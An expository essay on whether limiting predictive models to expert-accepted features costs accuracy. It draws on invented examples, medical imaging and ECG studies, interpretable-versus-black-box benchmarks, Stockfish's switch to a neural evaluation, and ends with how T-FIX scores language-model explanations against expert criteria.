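In an invented example, doctors accept sign A as a reason to suspect an illness but do not use sign B. Half of patients have A, half have B, and the two signs are independent, so each of the four combinations covers a quarter of patients. The average risk is 0.35 when A is absent and 0.8 when it is present, so a model restricted to A does best by predicting illness whenever A is present. A model that uses both signs should predict illness when either is present.

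| Signs present | Risk of illness | Errors using A alone | Errors using A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| B only | 0.6 | 60% | 40% |
| A only | 0.7 | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 0.9 | 10% | 10% |
| All patients | 0.575 | 27.5% | 22.5% |

Ignoring B therefore costs five percentage points, all of them among patients who have only B.

B looks more valuable when measured in bits than by error rate. Without either sign, the uncertainty about the illness is 0.984 bits. Knowing A reduces it to 0.828, and knowing both reduces it to 0.698, so ignoring B loses 0.130 bits, more than four-fifths of the information A provides. A lowers the error rate from 42.5% to 27.5%, and adding B lowers it by only a third as much.

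The two measures differ because an error rate changes only when a prediction changes. B also separates patients with a risk of 0.7 from those with a risk of 0.9. The model predicts illness for both groups, but a hospital with one free bed would want to know the difference. If the risk with B alone were 0.4 instead of 0.6, B would never change a prediction. The constraint would then add no errors, even though B would quadruple the risk for patients without A.

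### Learning error saved

These figures describe the best possible models. A real model learns from a limited number of patients and does somewhat worse than the best possible model with the same inputs. If *E* stands for this excess loss, then:

capability cost = *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) − (*E* of the unrestricted model − *E* of the restricted model)

The cost is negative, meaning that the restricted model is more accurate, when the unrestricted model's extra learning error exceeds the information lost.

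Suppose the hospital's record contains B along with 999 useless columns, and the unrestricted model fits a weight to each. A standard approximation is that each fitted weight adds about 0.72/*n* bits to the average loss, where *n* is the number of patients in the training data. With 2,000 patients, the 1,000 extra weights add about 0.36 bits, so the model restricted to A is better. The two models perform equally well at about 5,500 patients. With 50,000, the extra weights add only 0.014 bits, and the restriction raises the loss by nearly the full 0.130 bits. The approximation is crude with so many weights, and a method that shrinks useless weights towards zero would match the restricted model with far fewer patients. Because fitting weights adds to the loss, equal weights can also beat fitted ones in small samples.

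Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, prove a more general result. Their constraints apply to a model's explanations, such as its gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Requiring a gradient of zero for some feature everywhere amounts to making the model ignore that feature. In simplified form, they show that with high probability:

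error of the trained model ≤ lowest error among the allowed models + 2*R*ₙ(allowed models) + a term that shrinks as *n* grows

*R*ₙ, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well a set of models could fit *n* cases with random labels. A constraint makes the set smaller, so *R*ₙ falls, but the lowest error in the set may rise because the best model may violate the constraint. Experts annotate only a sample of cases, so a model that satisfies the constraint on those cases may violate it slightly on others. The full theorem also allows for this.

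When experts know a lot, the constraint may greatly reduce the number of labelled cases needed. For a linear model with many inputs and an idealised distribution of the data, the bound on *R*ₙ falls to about a tenth of its usual value if experts can specify the direction of the weights to within about 6 degrees. Without the constraint, the same reduction would take a hundred times as many labelled cases. For a small neural network, the bound improves only if the constraint is tight. These bounds are upper limits on error, so lowering them does not guarantee that the trained model will be more accurate.

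Pukdee and colleagues also tested their method on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, using rough hints from experts, such as treating the word "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. It was more accurate than the alternatives in most comparisons across different numbers of labelled examples. In a synthetic test with a neural network, its advantage was clear when labels were scarce, but a method without the constraint caught up once there were enough labels.

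The benefit of limiting a model to accepted features shrinks as the dataset grows, but the information lost stays the same. The limit may therefore appear not to reduce accuracy in a study of a few hundred patients, even though the same list of features would reduce it considerably in a model trained on a million records.

### When an expert supplies the right answer

Suppose the target in the invented example is a doctor's label instead of the illness, and the doctor labels a patient "high risk" whenever A is present. A model restricted to A predicts the label without error, so adding B cannot improve it, and the measured loss of accuracy from the restriction is zero. But the patients are the same, and the model is still wrong about the illness in 27.5% of cases. The measured loss would also be zero if the doctor were inconsistent, as long as the inconsistency were unrelated to B.

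Something similar happened with the knee X-rays, which come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from the study, each of one knee at one visit. Their model predicted the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which experts assign based on the findings in the bottleneck, so the restriction could hardly lose much information about the grade.

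Emma Pierson, one of Koh's co-authors, led a 2021 study that used the same number of observations from the same collection to predict how much pain patients reported. Patients had answered a survey about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, and their answers gave each knee a score from 0 (worst) to 100. Her team trained a neural network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 others. During training, the network also had to predict the grade and 18 other X-ray findings, to steer it towards medically meaningful features, but its pain prediction could use anything in the image.

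The researchers compared the network's score with the radiologists' grade. To make the comparison fair, they fitted a separate pain level to each of the five grades rather than assuming a straight-line relationship between grade and pain.

| What the measure accounts for | Radiologists' grade | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in pain (R-squared) | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Racial gap in pain | 9% | 43% |
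| Gap by income | 16% | 32% |
| Gap by education | 8% | 30% |

The racial gap was 10.6 points on the pain scale, with Black patients in more pain. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the original gap. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points.

To check their method, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the grade instead of pain, and it reached an R-squared of 0.87. So the X-rays contained nearly everything needed to reproduce the radiologists' grades, but those grades accounted for only a tenth of the variation in pain. Testing a model against the grade alone would not have shown that the images contained information about pain that the grade missed.

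The difference could affect treatment. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible for replacement surgery if it has severe pain and severe arthritis. Under this rule, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified when arthritis severity was measured by grade, and 22% qualified when it was measured by the network's score. Both measures classified the same total number of knees as severe. They call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide and could not test whether the extra operations would help.

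### How much the grade really missed

A single grade covers only a few of the features radiologists accept, so comparing the network with it may exaggerate what radiologists miss. Including the other 18 findings, such as bone spurs and cysts, might have closed the gap. When the researchers adjusted for all the findings, the link between the network's score and pain barely changed, which suggests that the network had not just reweighted familiar signs. But radiologists had recorded most of those findings only for patients who developed visible arthritis during the study, and the researchers set them to zero for everyone else.

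MRI scans were available for 22% of the observations, which allowed a fuller comparison. The X-ray findings and a summary of the MRI findings together had an R-squared of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the network, which used only the X-ray. Adding accepted features therefore narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The network might also have had an unfair advantage because its score can take any value, while the radiologists' grade has only five. Sorting the scores into five groups of the same sizes as the grades reduced R-squared only from 0.16 to 0.15. The grouped score matched the grade only 49% of the time, so the network was ranking knees differently from the radiologists.

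Another possibility is that the network recognised something about the patient or the clinic that predicts pain without affecting the knee. Pierson and colleagues made several checks:

- The network might have inferred race or social class from the image. Adjusting for race, income and education reduced the coefficient linking its score to pain from 0.94 to 0.83, and it predicted pain better than the grade within every one of these groups.
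- It might have picked up body weight, age or the place where the X-ray was taken. Adjusting for a long list of such factors, including smoking and past knee injuries, reduced the coefficient to 0.77.
- It might have learned quirks of particular clinics. When the researchers trained it at four of the five sites and tested it at the fifth, its average R-squared was 0.13, still above the grade's 0.10.

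Some of the network's advantage seems to come from characteristics of the patients and sites, but most of its relationship with pain remained after the adjustments. The checks cover only factors the study recorded. Grote and Keeling (2022) point out in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* that the researchers gave no causal explanation for their view that the extra pain originates in the knee.

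The racial mix of the training patients also affected how much of the racial gap a network accounted for. Doctors developed the grade decades ago in white British populations. Networks trained on diverse samples accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grade did, while a network trained on a sample of the same size without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much.

Even the better score left 84% of the variation in pain unexplained, so it would be a poor guide to how much pain a particular patient feels. Pierson and colleagues also could not say which features of the knee the network used. Heatmaps showed only that it relied on the joint area. The study can therefore estimate how much information the grade leaves out, but it does not identify a new sign that radiologists could add to their list.

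### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

The knee study seems to conflict with computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's well-known claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) limits that claim to tables of data with noisy outcomes, such as whether someone will commit another crime. People with the same recorded facts can have different outcomes, so even the best model makes many mistakes. In image recognition, the picture usually determines the answer, and Rudin accepts that complex neural networks are better there.

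The argument, which also appears in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), starts from the fact that many different models often predict about equally well. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within some small margin ε of the lowest:

error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + ε

Noise tends to make this set larger. It makes complex models generalise poorly, so analysts turn to simpler model types, and a larger share of those models perform about equally well. A large set contains neighbourhoods of similar functions. For example, a jagged risk curve has smoother curves close to it that make nearly the same predictions. If simple functions can approximate complex ones closely enough, each neighbourhood contains a simple model that is almost as accurate as the complex one at its centre.

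Rudin's experience with New York's power grid fits this account. Her team had to predict manhole fires and explosions from repair dispatchers' notes and cable records, some from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and engineers who could read the simpler model helped the team find problems in the data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a competition dataset that turned out to have accurate interpretable models, although the organisers had thought none existed.

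Analysts usually can't measure the size of the Rashomon set in advance, but Rudin and colleagues give a rule of thumb. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the data, the set is probably large, and a simple model is worth looking for.

### Recent comparisons

The result depends greatly on which models count as simple. Rudin includes generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Such a model can show the risk of reoffending falling with age and then levelling off, while a linear model has to use a straight line. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees and can also include some pairs of features.

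Comparisons of average accuracy support Rudin. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the explainable boosting machine had a mean AUROC of 0.919 across 40 datasets, and two leading black-box methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, both had 0.917. The explainable boosting machine's small lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. The published averages imply that all three methods scored about 0.908 or 0.909 on the other 24. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) also cite a study of additive models by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, as strong evidence against a trade-off.

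Head-to-head rankings are less favourable to the explainable boosting machine. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets using Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. With default settings, the explainable boosting machine (1202) and LightGBM (1206) were almost level. After the researchers tuned both and combined several versions of each, LightGBM rose to 1532 and the explainable boosting machine to 1292. With a 240-point lead, LightGBM should win about 80% of the time.

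These results are compatible because a model can lose often but by small margins. On average, the best method on each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the explainable boosting machine's. For yes-or-no outcomes, Erickson and colleagues define error as 1 minus AUROC, so a reduction of that size would raise an AUROC of 0.900 to 0.914. Whether this matters depends on how many decisions the model informs and how serious its mistakes are.

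Black boxes have since improved. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that learns from many tables in advance and can then predict from a new one without further training. Its strongest version is rated 1910 on the same 51 datasets, compared with 1404 for tuned LightGBM. This is some evidence against Rudin's 2025 remark that complex neural networks had made little difference on noisy problems, but the results do not separate noisy datasets from the rest and include no interpretable models. Ratings from the two studies are also not directly comparable, because each rating depends on which models were included.

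Simple models can also fail badly when their form does not suit the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. *XNNTab* (2025) scores models from 0 to 1 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a decision tree scored 0.932 and the paper's interpretable network 0.955. On another, logistic regression nearly matched XGBoost, scoring 0.701 against 0.716. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so an analyst may have to try several before concluding that no simple model is good enough.

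### Simple models are not necessarily limited to accepted features

In all these comparisons, the interpretable models could use the same columns as the black boxes. In the formula, *C* was the same as *X*, so no information was lost. Any difference in accuracy came from the form of the model and how well it learned. We can therefore learn little from these results about how much accuracy is lost by removing columns that experts do not accept.

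The invented example shows the effects of the two kinds of restriction separately. The best rule for patients with signs A and B is to predict illness if at least one sign is present. This two-item checklist is about as simple as a model can be, and its error rate of 22.5% is the lowest possible, so requiring a simple model does not reduce accuracy here. Removing B, however, raises the lowest possible error rate by five points, to 27.5%. If ε is less than five points, the Rashomon set contains no model that uses A alone, however many other models it contains.

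*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests that a large set of accurate models may include some that rely more on trusted features. This can happen when the trusted features contain the same information as the others. If B nearly always occurred together with a third sign that doctors did trust, a model could drop B and lose little accuracy. Whether the trusted features are sufficient depends on the data, and the existence of many good models does not guarantee it.

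Using fewer features can also harm some patients more than others. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that additive models using only a few variables could miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups. In the invented example, leaving out B makes predictions worse only for patients who have B alone, and an average over all patients hides how bad those predictions are.

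A study could train four models to predict the actual outcome: a flexible and a simple model with all the inputs, and the same pair with only the accepted features. With enough data, the gap between the two flexible models estimates the accuracy lost by excluding the other inputs. The gap between a flexible and a simple model with the same inputs estimates the accuracy lost by using a simpler model. Repeating the comparison with larger training samples would show whether a restriction that appears harmless in a small study reduces accuracy when there is more data. The knee study comes close to the first comparison, but its main results compare the network with a single grade. A flexible model trained to predict pain from all the radiologists' findings would give a better estimate of what their accepted features leave out.

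## Signals that predict but that experts do not use

Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 people a year in the United States, according to Scientific American. An implanted defibrillator can shock the heart out of a lethal rhythm, but doctors have to decide in advance who needs one. They rely mainly on the left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, and treat 35% or less as a warning sign. Most people who die suddenly never had their LVEF measured, and only a minority of those with a measurement had a low value. Two-thirds of the defibrillators implanted because of a low LVEF never deliver a life-saving shock.

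In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor in the ECG. They trained a neural network on 262,554 ECGs from 75,157 patients in Halland, Sweden, to predict whether a death certificate would record a cardiac death outside hospital within a year. Before any analysis, they set aside the records of 40% of the patients and opened them only after *Nature* had provisionally accepted the paper. The main test used 113,072 of these ECGs, from patients under 80 without a defibrillator.

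The network's AUROC was 0.872, compared with 0.697 for a standard ten-year cardiovascular risk score. The researchers used six defibrillator trials to decide whom to flag. In the median trial, 4.9% of the control group died suddenly each year, so the researchers flagged the largest group whose risk was reliably higher than that.

| Group | Share of ECGs | Sudden death within a year |
|---|---|---|
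| Flagged by the network | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| Low LVEF | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Both | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Flagged by the network, LVEF normal or unknown | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Low LVEF, not flagged by the network | 1.6% | 3.4% |

The two methods mostly flag different people, partly because only 22.5% of the ECGs came with an LVEF measurement. But the network also flagged a group whose measured LVEF was normal and whose risk was 6.4%. LVEF still adds information, since patients flagged by both methods had the highest risk. By these figures, the network's group accounts for roughly a quarter of the sudden deaths and the low-LVEF group for about 15%, so most of the deaths occurred among people neither method flagged.

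The accuracy doctors lose by relying on accepted signs is harder to estimate, because LVEF is only one of those signs. Of the ECGs followed by a sudden death, 46% came from patients diagnosed with heart failure or heart muscle disease, and 45% from patients with a recent raised troponin. For the other ECGs, the figures were 7% and 12%. A formula using all such signs, fitted to the same deaths, might do much better than LVEF alone, and better than a general risk score designed for another purpose.

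*Enhancing the diagnosis of functionally relevant coronary artery disease with machine learning* reports AUROCs for four ways of detecting the disease. A neural network that analysed the ECG scored 0.71, and a collection of decision trees fitted to clinical data scored 0.70. The cardiologist's assessment after a stress test scored 0.64, and a program that used only ST depression, the dip in the ECG that experts accept as a sign of the disease, scored 0.58. Much of the improvement over the cardiologist may therefore have come from combining information better, as in Meehl's studies, and little from an unrecognised signal in the ECG.

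### Race, sex and age in medical images

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The networks also worked on images from hospitals outside the training data.

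Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Removing the information about bone density from the X-rays made little difference. The networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, and they still worked on images so heavily filtered that no anatomy was visible. The researchers could not identify any feature that explained the result.

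The results for heart ultrasound were different. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos, including videos from another institution. This is less mysterious, because cardiologists have documented how hearts change with age and differ between the sexes, even if they don't routinely use ultrasound to judge a patient's age. The predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to the other institution. The networks seemed to infer race from other characteristics that are more common in some racial groups than in others. Something similar could explain the X-ray results if the relevant characteristic was missing from the records.

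A network trained to predict illness could detect a patient's race and use it, so that unequal treatment in the past affects its predictions. Restricting the inputs to accepted measurements would not necessarily prevent this. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, which are among the most widely accepted measurements in medicine.

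### Stockfish drops its hand-written rules

In chess, researchers can directly measure the effect of replacing expert rules, because a computer can play tens of thousands of games with and without them. Stockfish, a free chess engine, chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and scoring each resulting position. Until 2020, it calculated the score using rules based on chess concepts, which experts had written into the program and the developers had tuned over many test games. The developers then replaced these rules with a small neural network called NNUE, which starts from basic facts about the position. It was trained on the scores of millions of positions, each obtained by searching several moves ahead.

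The developers added the network on 6 August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* gives the results of two matches between the new evaluation and the old one. In the larger match, the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored *s* = 63.0%, which converts to a difference in Elo rating:

400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)) ≈ 93 points

In the second match, which had 40,000 games, more computing power and more time per move, the difference was 89 points. Both versions used the same kind of search, so these figures come close to isolating the effect of the evaluation.

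Differences in strength between Stockfish releases reflect changes besides the network. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12 gained about 130 Elo points over Stockfish 11, which the Stockfish team attributed to the network and to retuning the whole engine. Stockfish 13 gained at least another 35 points, but by then the developers had retrained the network on billions of positions, made its code faster and improved the search.

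The expert rules remained useful for a while because they were quicker to calculate than the network. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a hybrid from August 2020 that used the network for fairly balanced positions and the old rules where one side was well ahead in material, which added about 20 points. But the developers stopped improving the rules after Stockfish 12, and the rules eventually fell about 250 points behind the network, according to the project's wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Part of that gap comes from three years of work on the network alone.

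Stockfish's developers deleted the rules in the summer of 2023. The rules made up about a quarter of the code, but removing them weakened the engine by only about 2 points in matches of 100,000 games. *Remove classical evaluation* explains that the team had kept them hoping to get ideas for improving the network or the search, but never did. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the rules, uses a second neural network to judge lopsided positions quickly.

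The 93 points measure the combined effect of two restrictions. The old evaluation used only concepts that chess experts had thought of, and combined them only with the experts' formulas. A flexible network that received only the experts' concepts would show how much of the loss came from each restriction, as the four-model comparison would in medicine.

Chess also differs from hospital records in two ways that make an unexplained signal unusually safe to trust: the rules are the same in training and in use, and developers can check as often as they like whether the system wins games.

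### Asthma and the hospital's signature

A well-known warning comes from a 1990s project that the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of their models learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because doctors knew that pneumonia was dangerous for them and gave them more intensive care.

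An accurate prediction could be fatal here, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma. It kills 20% of asthma patients under ordinary care and 5% under intensive care, and hospitals give all of them intensive care. The records then show death rates of 5% with asthma and 10% without. A model that reproduces those rates is accurate as long as asthma patients keep getting intensive care. If a hospital sends them home because their predicted risk is low, at least 20% of them may die.

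The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rules. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but they decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern along with others that nobody could see. This is a strong argument for using models that people can read, but a weaker one for limiting them to accepted features. Every doctor would have accepted asthma as a feature, and the model's error was in the direction of its effect.

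Other misleading signals have nothing to do with the patient. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that appeared to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to recognise where the X-ray was taken. Models for COVID-19 did the same. Such a shortcut can make a model look accurate when researchers test it on images pooled from several hospitals. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of patients have pneumonia at one and 2% at the other. A model that detects only the hospital has an AUROC of 0.76 on the pooled images. Within either hospital, or at a third one, its AUROC is 0.5.

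If a radiologist filled in a checklist of accepted findings, it would exclude the hospital's signature. But if a network detects the findings, the signature could still affect their scores, just as a bird's species affected the scores for its hidden legs.

### Clinicians' expectations and prostate cancer

A one-way rule like those in the prostate cancer study would have corrected the asthma model. Vallon and colleagues based their rules on a survey of five clinicians and further discussion with a clinician on the team. The rules covered nine features that should only lower the predicted chance of survival, including age, tumour stage and other illnesses. When the model was trained on 68,345 patients, its AUROC was 0.77 both with and without the rules.

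The researchers also trained both versions on smaller samples, drawing 300 training sets of each size. With 100 or 200 patients, the rules improved accuracy. With more patients, up to 8,000, the two versions were equally accurate, but their predictions for individual patients still differed. The unconstrained model's odd patterns persisted even with the full training data and in ranges with many patients.

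The AUROC therefore could not show which version to trust, but the clinicians' knowledge gave a reason to choose one. In a small experiment, six clinicians compared explanations from both versions for 216 patients. The more the explanations differed, the more clearly the clinicians' choices favored one version.

This result does not apply to removing features, because both versions could use all 23 columns, and no rule constrained 14 of them. The clinicians' expectations could also be wrong, or right about biology but wrong about these patients, all of whom doctors had selected for surgery or radiotherapy. Still, the equal AUROCs suggest that any real information in the violations was too slight to matter for ranking patients on this task.

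### Separating a signal from a shortcut

The simplest test is to try the model somewhere else. Obermeyer and colleagues applied their ECG network, without retraining, to 251,858 ECGs from a health system in San Diego. The records there did not include causes of death, so the network instead predicted diagnoses of the dangerous heart rhythms that lead to sudden death, with an AUROC of 0.822. In Taiwan, it distinguished 96 emergency patients whose hearts had stopped because of such a rhythm from 4,011 other emergency patients with an AUROC of 0.767, using ECGs typically recorded about a year earlier. The network's performance in both places is unlikely to depend on a quirk of Halland's clinics.

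However, a model's score at a new hospital can depend on how well that hospital records diagnoses. The network's AUROC for the same dangerous rhythms was only 0.717 in Sweden, so it seemed to work better abroad than at home. At the same predicted risk, American patients were six times as likely as Swedish patients to have such a diagnosis on record. The researchers attribute this partly to American hospitals' financial incentives to look for these rhythms and document them. Worse record-keeping could likewise lower a model's score, so a poor result at a new hospital doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut.

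The study's referees disagreed about how much these tests were worth. In the *Peer Review File*, one called some of them "forced" because the patient groups were so different, and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them. Obermeyer replied that the variety was useful because no single measure of sudden death is perfect. Another referee was disappointed that the team had not released the network's weights, the learned numbers that other researchers would need to run it on their own patients.

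Testing a model at new hospitals also cannot expose an error that all hospitals share. If doctors everywhere treat pneumonia more intensively in people with asthma, the asthma pattern will hold at every site. Likewise, if a model uses race as a stand-in for poorer care, that pattern will hold wherever care is unequal.

Researchers can address that weakness by controlling for confounders, which affect both the signal and the outcome and so create a misleading link between them. They can adjust for confounders statistically, as in the knee-pain study, or check whether the signal also predicts something it should not. Obermeyer and colleagues used the second method in Taiwan. If the ECG network had only been detecting poor health in general, it should also have predicted cardiac arrests that began with a lung or brain problem. Its AUROC for those was 0.582, close to chance.

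Researchers can adjust statistically only for factors that somebody recorded. Gichoya and colleagues tested every explanation they could think of and still could not say how the networks recognised race, so they may have missed a confounder. Adjustment can also hide a real signal. Obermeyer and colleagues suspect that their network detects fine scarring in the heart muscle. If scarring causes both heart failure and sudden death, adjusting for heart failure would remove part of the effect they were looking for.

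Neither kind of test shows whether acting on the signal helps anyone, but the ECG study offers some indirect evidence. Among flagged patients, those who already had a defibrillator were 54% less likely to die suddenly than the researchers' calculation predicted. There is some reason to trust this method, because it gave a 67% reduction for patients with a low LVEF, within the range of 50% to 88% found in randomised trials.

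Flagged patients with a defibrillator had a sudden death rate 3.6 percentage points lower than predicted, but their overall death rate was 12.6 points lower. This larger gap is puzzling because a defibrillator prevents only deaths from dangerous heart rhythms. Either many deaths from these rhythms fell outside the study's definition of sudden death, or doctors had given the devices to patients who were healthier in other ways. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounding could bias their estimates.

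They call for a randomised trial because many promising predictors have failed to identify patients who benefit from defibrillators. If flagged patients are randomly assigned to get the device or not, doctors' choices cannot explain a difference in survival. But finding no benefit would not prove that the signal was a shortcut, because a model can correctly predict deaths that the device cannot prevent. A trial that did find a benefit would establish only an average for the patients and equipment involved. It would not show what the network had detected, or whether the benefit would stay the same after a hospital bought new ECG machines or a company retrained the network.

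### Whether anyone needs to understand the signal

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out, and then replies to, the philosopher Alex London's argument that doctors already accept treatments without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. London argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can explain it, and that choosing a less accurate model puts their health at risk. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of a compensating benefit.

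Others extend the argument to doctors. People are often mistaken about their own reasons and invent plausible ones afterwards, so a doctor's recommendation may be as opaque as a neural network's.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that examples like aspirin count against banning opaque models altogether. But they argue that interpretability still matters, mainly because a model's accuracy is not the same as its effect on patients. A prediction helps only if a doctor responds to it well. Doctors may ignore a model they cannot understand, and a designer who wants the model to help has to take that into account, even if it is mere prejudice.

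Doctors also use models for different purposes. Some pathologists in a study that Hatherley and colleagues cite wanted a model only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves, and said it did not have to be very accurate for that. A doctor who can see why the model chose an area can better judge whether it matters. Explaining an opaque model afterwards may not help, because the explanation only approximates how the model works. A highlighted patch on a breast scan, for example, gives a physician who disagrees with the model little reason to change her mind.

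London's best reply is that all of this can be measured. Hatherley and colleagues are predicting an effect on patients' health, so a trial could give some doctors the accurate opaque model and others the interpretable one, then compare how their patients fare. If doctors ignore or misuse the opaque model, that will worsen its results. If patients fared better with the interpretable model, London would have the assurance he asks for and no reason to object to that model.

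The best reply is that the same standard applies to the opaque model. Without a trial, a higher AUROC is not evidence of better health, so London cannot assume that the more accurate model is safer. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a model's inputs change with the equipment, the patients and the way staff keep records, whereas an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital. Someone who can read the model has some chance of noticing when it goes wrong, as the pneumonia researchers did before any patient was harmed.

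This second reply is strongest when doctors have no independent way to check a prediction, but they can check the ECG network's. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest confirming the risk by monitoring the patient's heart at home, and any cardiologist would accept a recorded episode of a dangerous rhythm as a reason to act. Doctors would then use the network only to choose whom to monitor, and would rely on the recordings to decide who has surgery. The researchers have also traced part of the signal to a visible slur in the ECG, so the prediction is now partly explained.

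Doctors who monitor patients until they have accepted evidence will act too late for those whose first dangerous rhythm is fatal. The study describes a 75-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with light-headedness. Doctors found a dangerous rhythm, a normal LVEF of 50% and clear arteries, and scheduled her for a defibrillator, but she died before the operation. The network would have flagged an ECG from a routine visit four months before she fell ill. Monitoring her from then might have saved her, if the rhythm had appeared while she was wearing the device.

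## Written explanations scored against expert criteria

The ECG network gives a doctor a risk score without reasons. A language model can write a paragraph of reasons for any prediction, but someone then has to judge whether specialists would accept them. Asking experts to read every explanation is slow and expensive, so Havaldar and colleagues designed T-FIX to use their time only once per task, when they decide on a list of criteria. A language model then compares each new explanation with the list.

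### How T-FIX scores an explanation

A language model, OpenAI's o3, also drafted the criteria by searching the literature and proposing a list for each of seven tasks. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) could then delete, add or reword items, and they left about 90% of the drafts unchanged. This may be because the drafts were good. But people who see a machine's suggestion before forming their own view tend to defer to it, so the experts might have written different lists if they had started from scratch.

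The sepsis list has nine criteria, including a positive SIRS result, an age of 65 or more, a lactate of at least 2 mmol/L, a two-point rise in the SOFA score, and a shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) of at least 1.

Once a model has written an explanation, a second model, the evaluator, scores it in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions, so a model gains nothing by making the same point twice.
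2. It discards claims that the patient's record does not support or that do not help to explain the prediction. On average, 77% of claims survive.
3. It groups the remaining claims by criterion. A claim can belong to several groups or to none.
4. It marks how well each group matches its criterion: 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match.

Each claim then takes the highest mark of any group it belongs to. Discarded and ungrouped claims get 0. If the explanation makes *n* claims with marks *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, its score is their average:

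T-FIX score = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *n*

An early version marked each claim on its own, without groups. The experts objected because some criteria, such as SIRS, need several facts at once. The researchers also dropped a scale with steps of 0.1 because it was unclear how a 0.4 differed from a 0.6.

### A sepsis explanation scored by hand

Suppose the record of a 71-year-old woman shows a temperature of 38.9°C, a heart rate of 112, a systolic blood pressure of 124 and a high platelet count. A model predicts sepsis and explains: "She has a temperature of 38.9°C and a heart rate of 112. She is elderly, her platelet count is raised, and she looks distressed." An evaluator might mark the five claims like this:

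| Claim | Match | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 38.9°C | SIRS: complete | 1 |
| Heart rate of 112 | SIRS: complete; shock index: partial | 1 |
| Elderly | Age: partial | 0.5 |
| Raised platelet count | SOFA: none | 0 |
| Looks distressed | Discarded | 0 |

Fever and a fast heart rate together satisfy SIRS, so each gets a full point. The heart rate is only half of the shock index, but the claim is scored on its better match. "Elderly" gets half a point because the criterion gives a specific age. A high platelet count gets no points because the SOFA criterion is a low count, and distress gets none because the record has no entry for it. The total is 2.5 points across five claims, which gives a score of 0.5.

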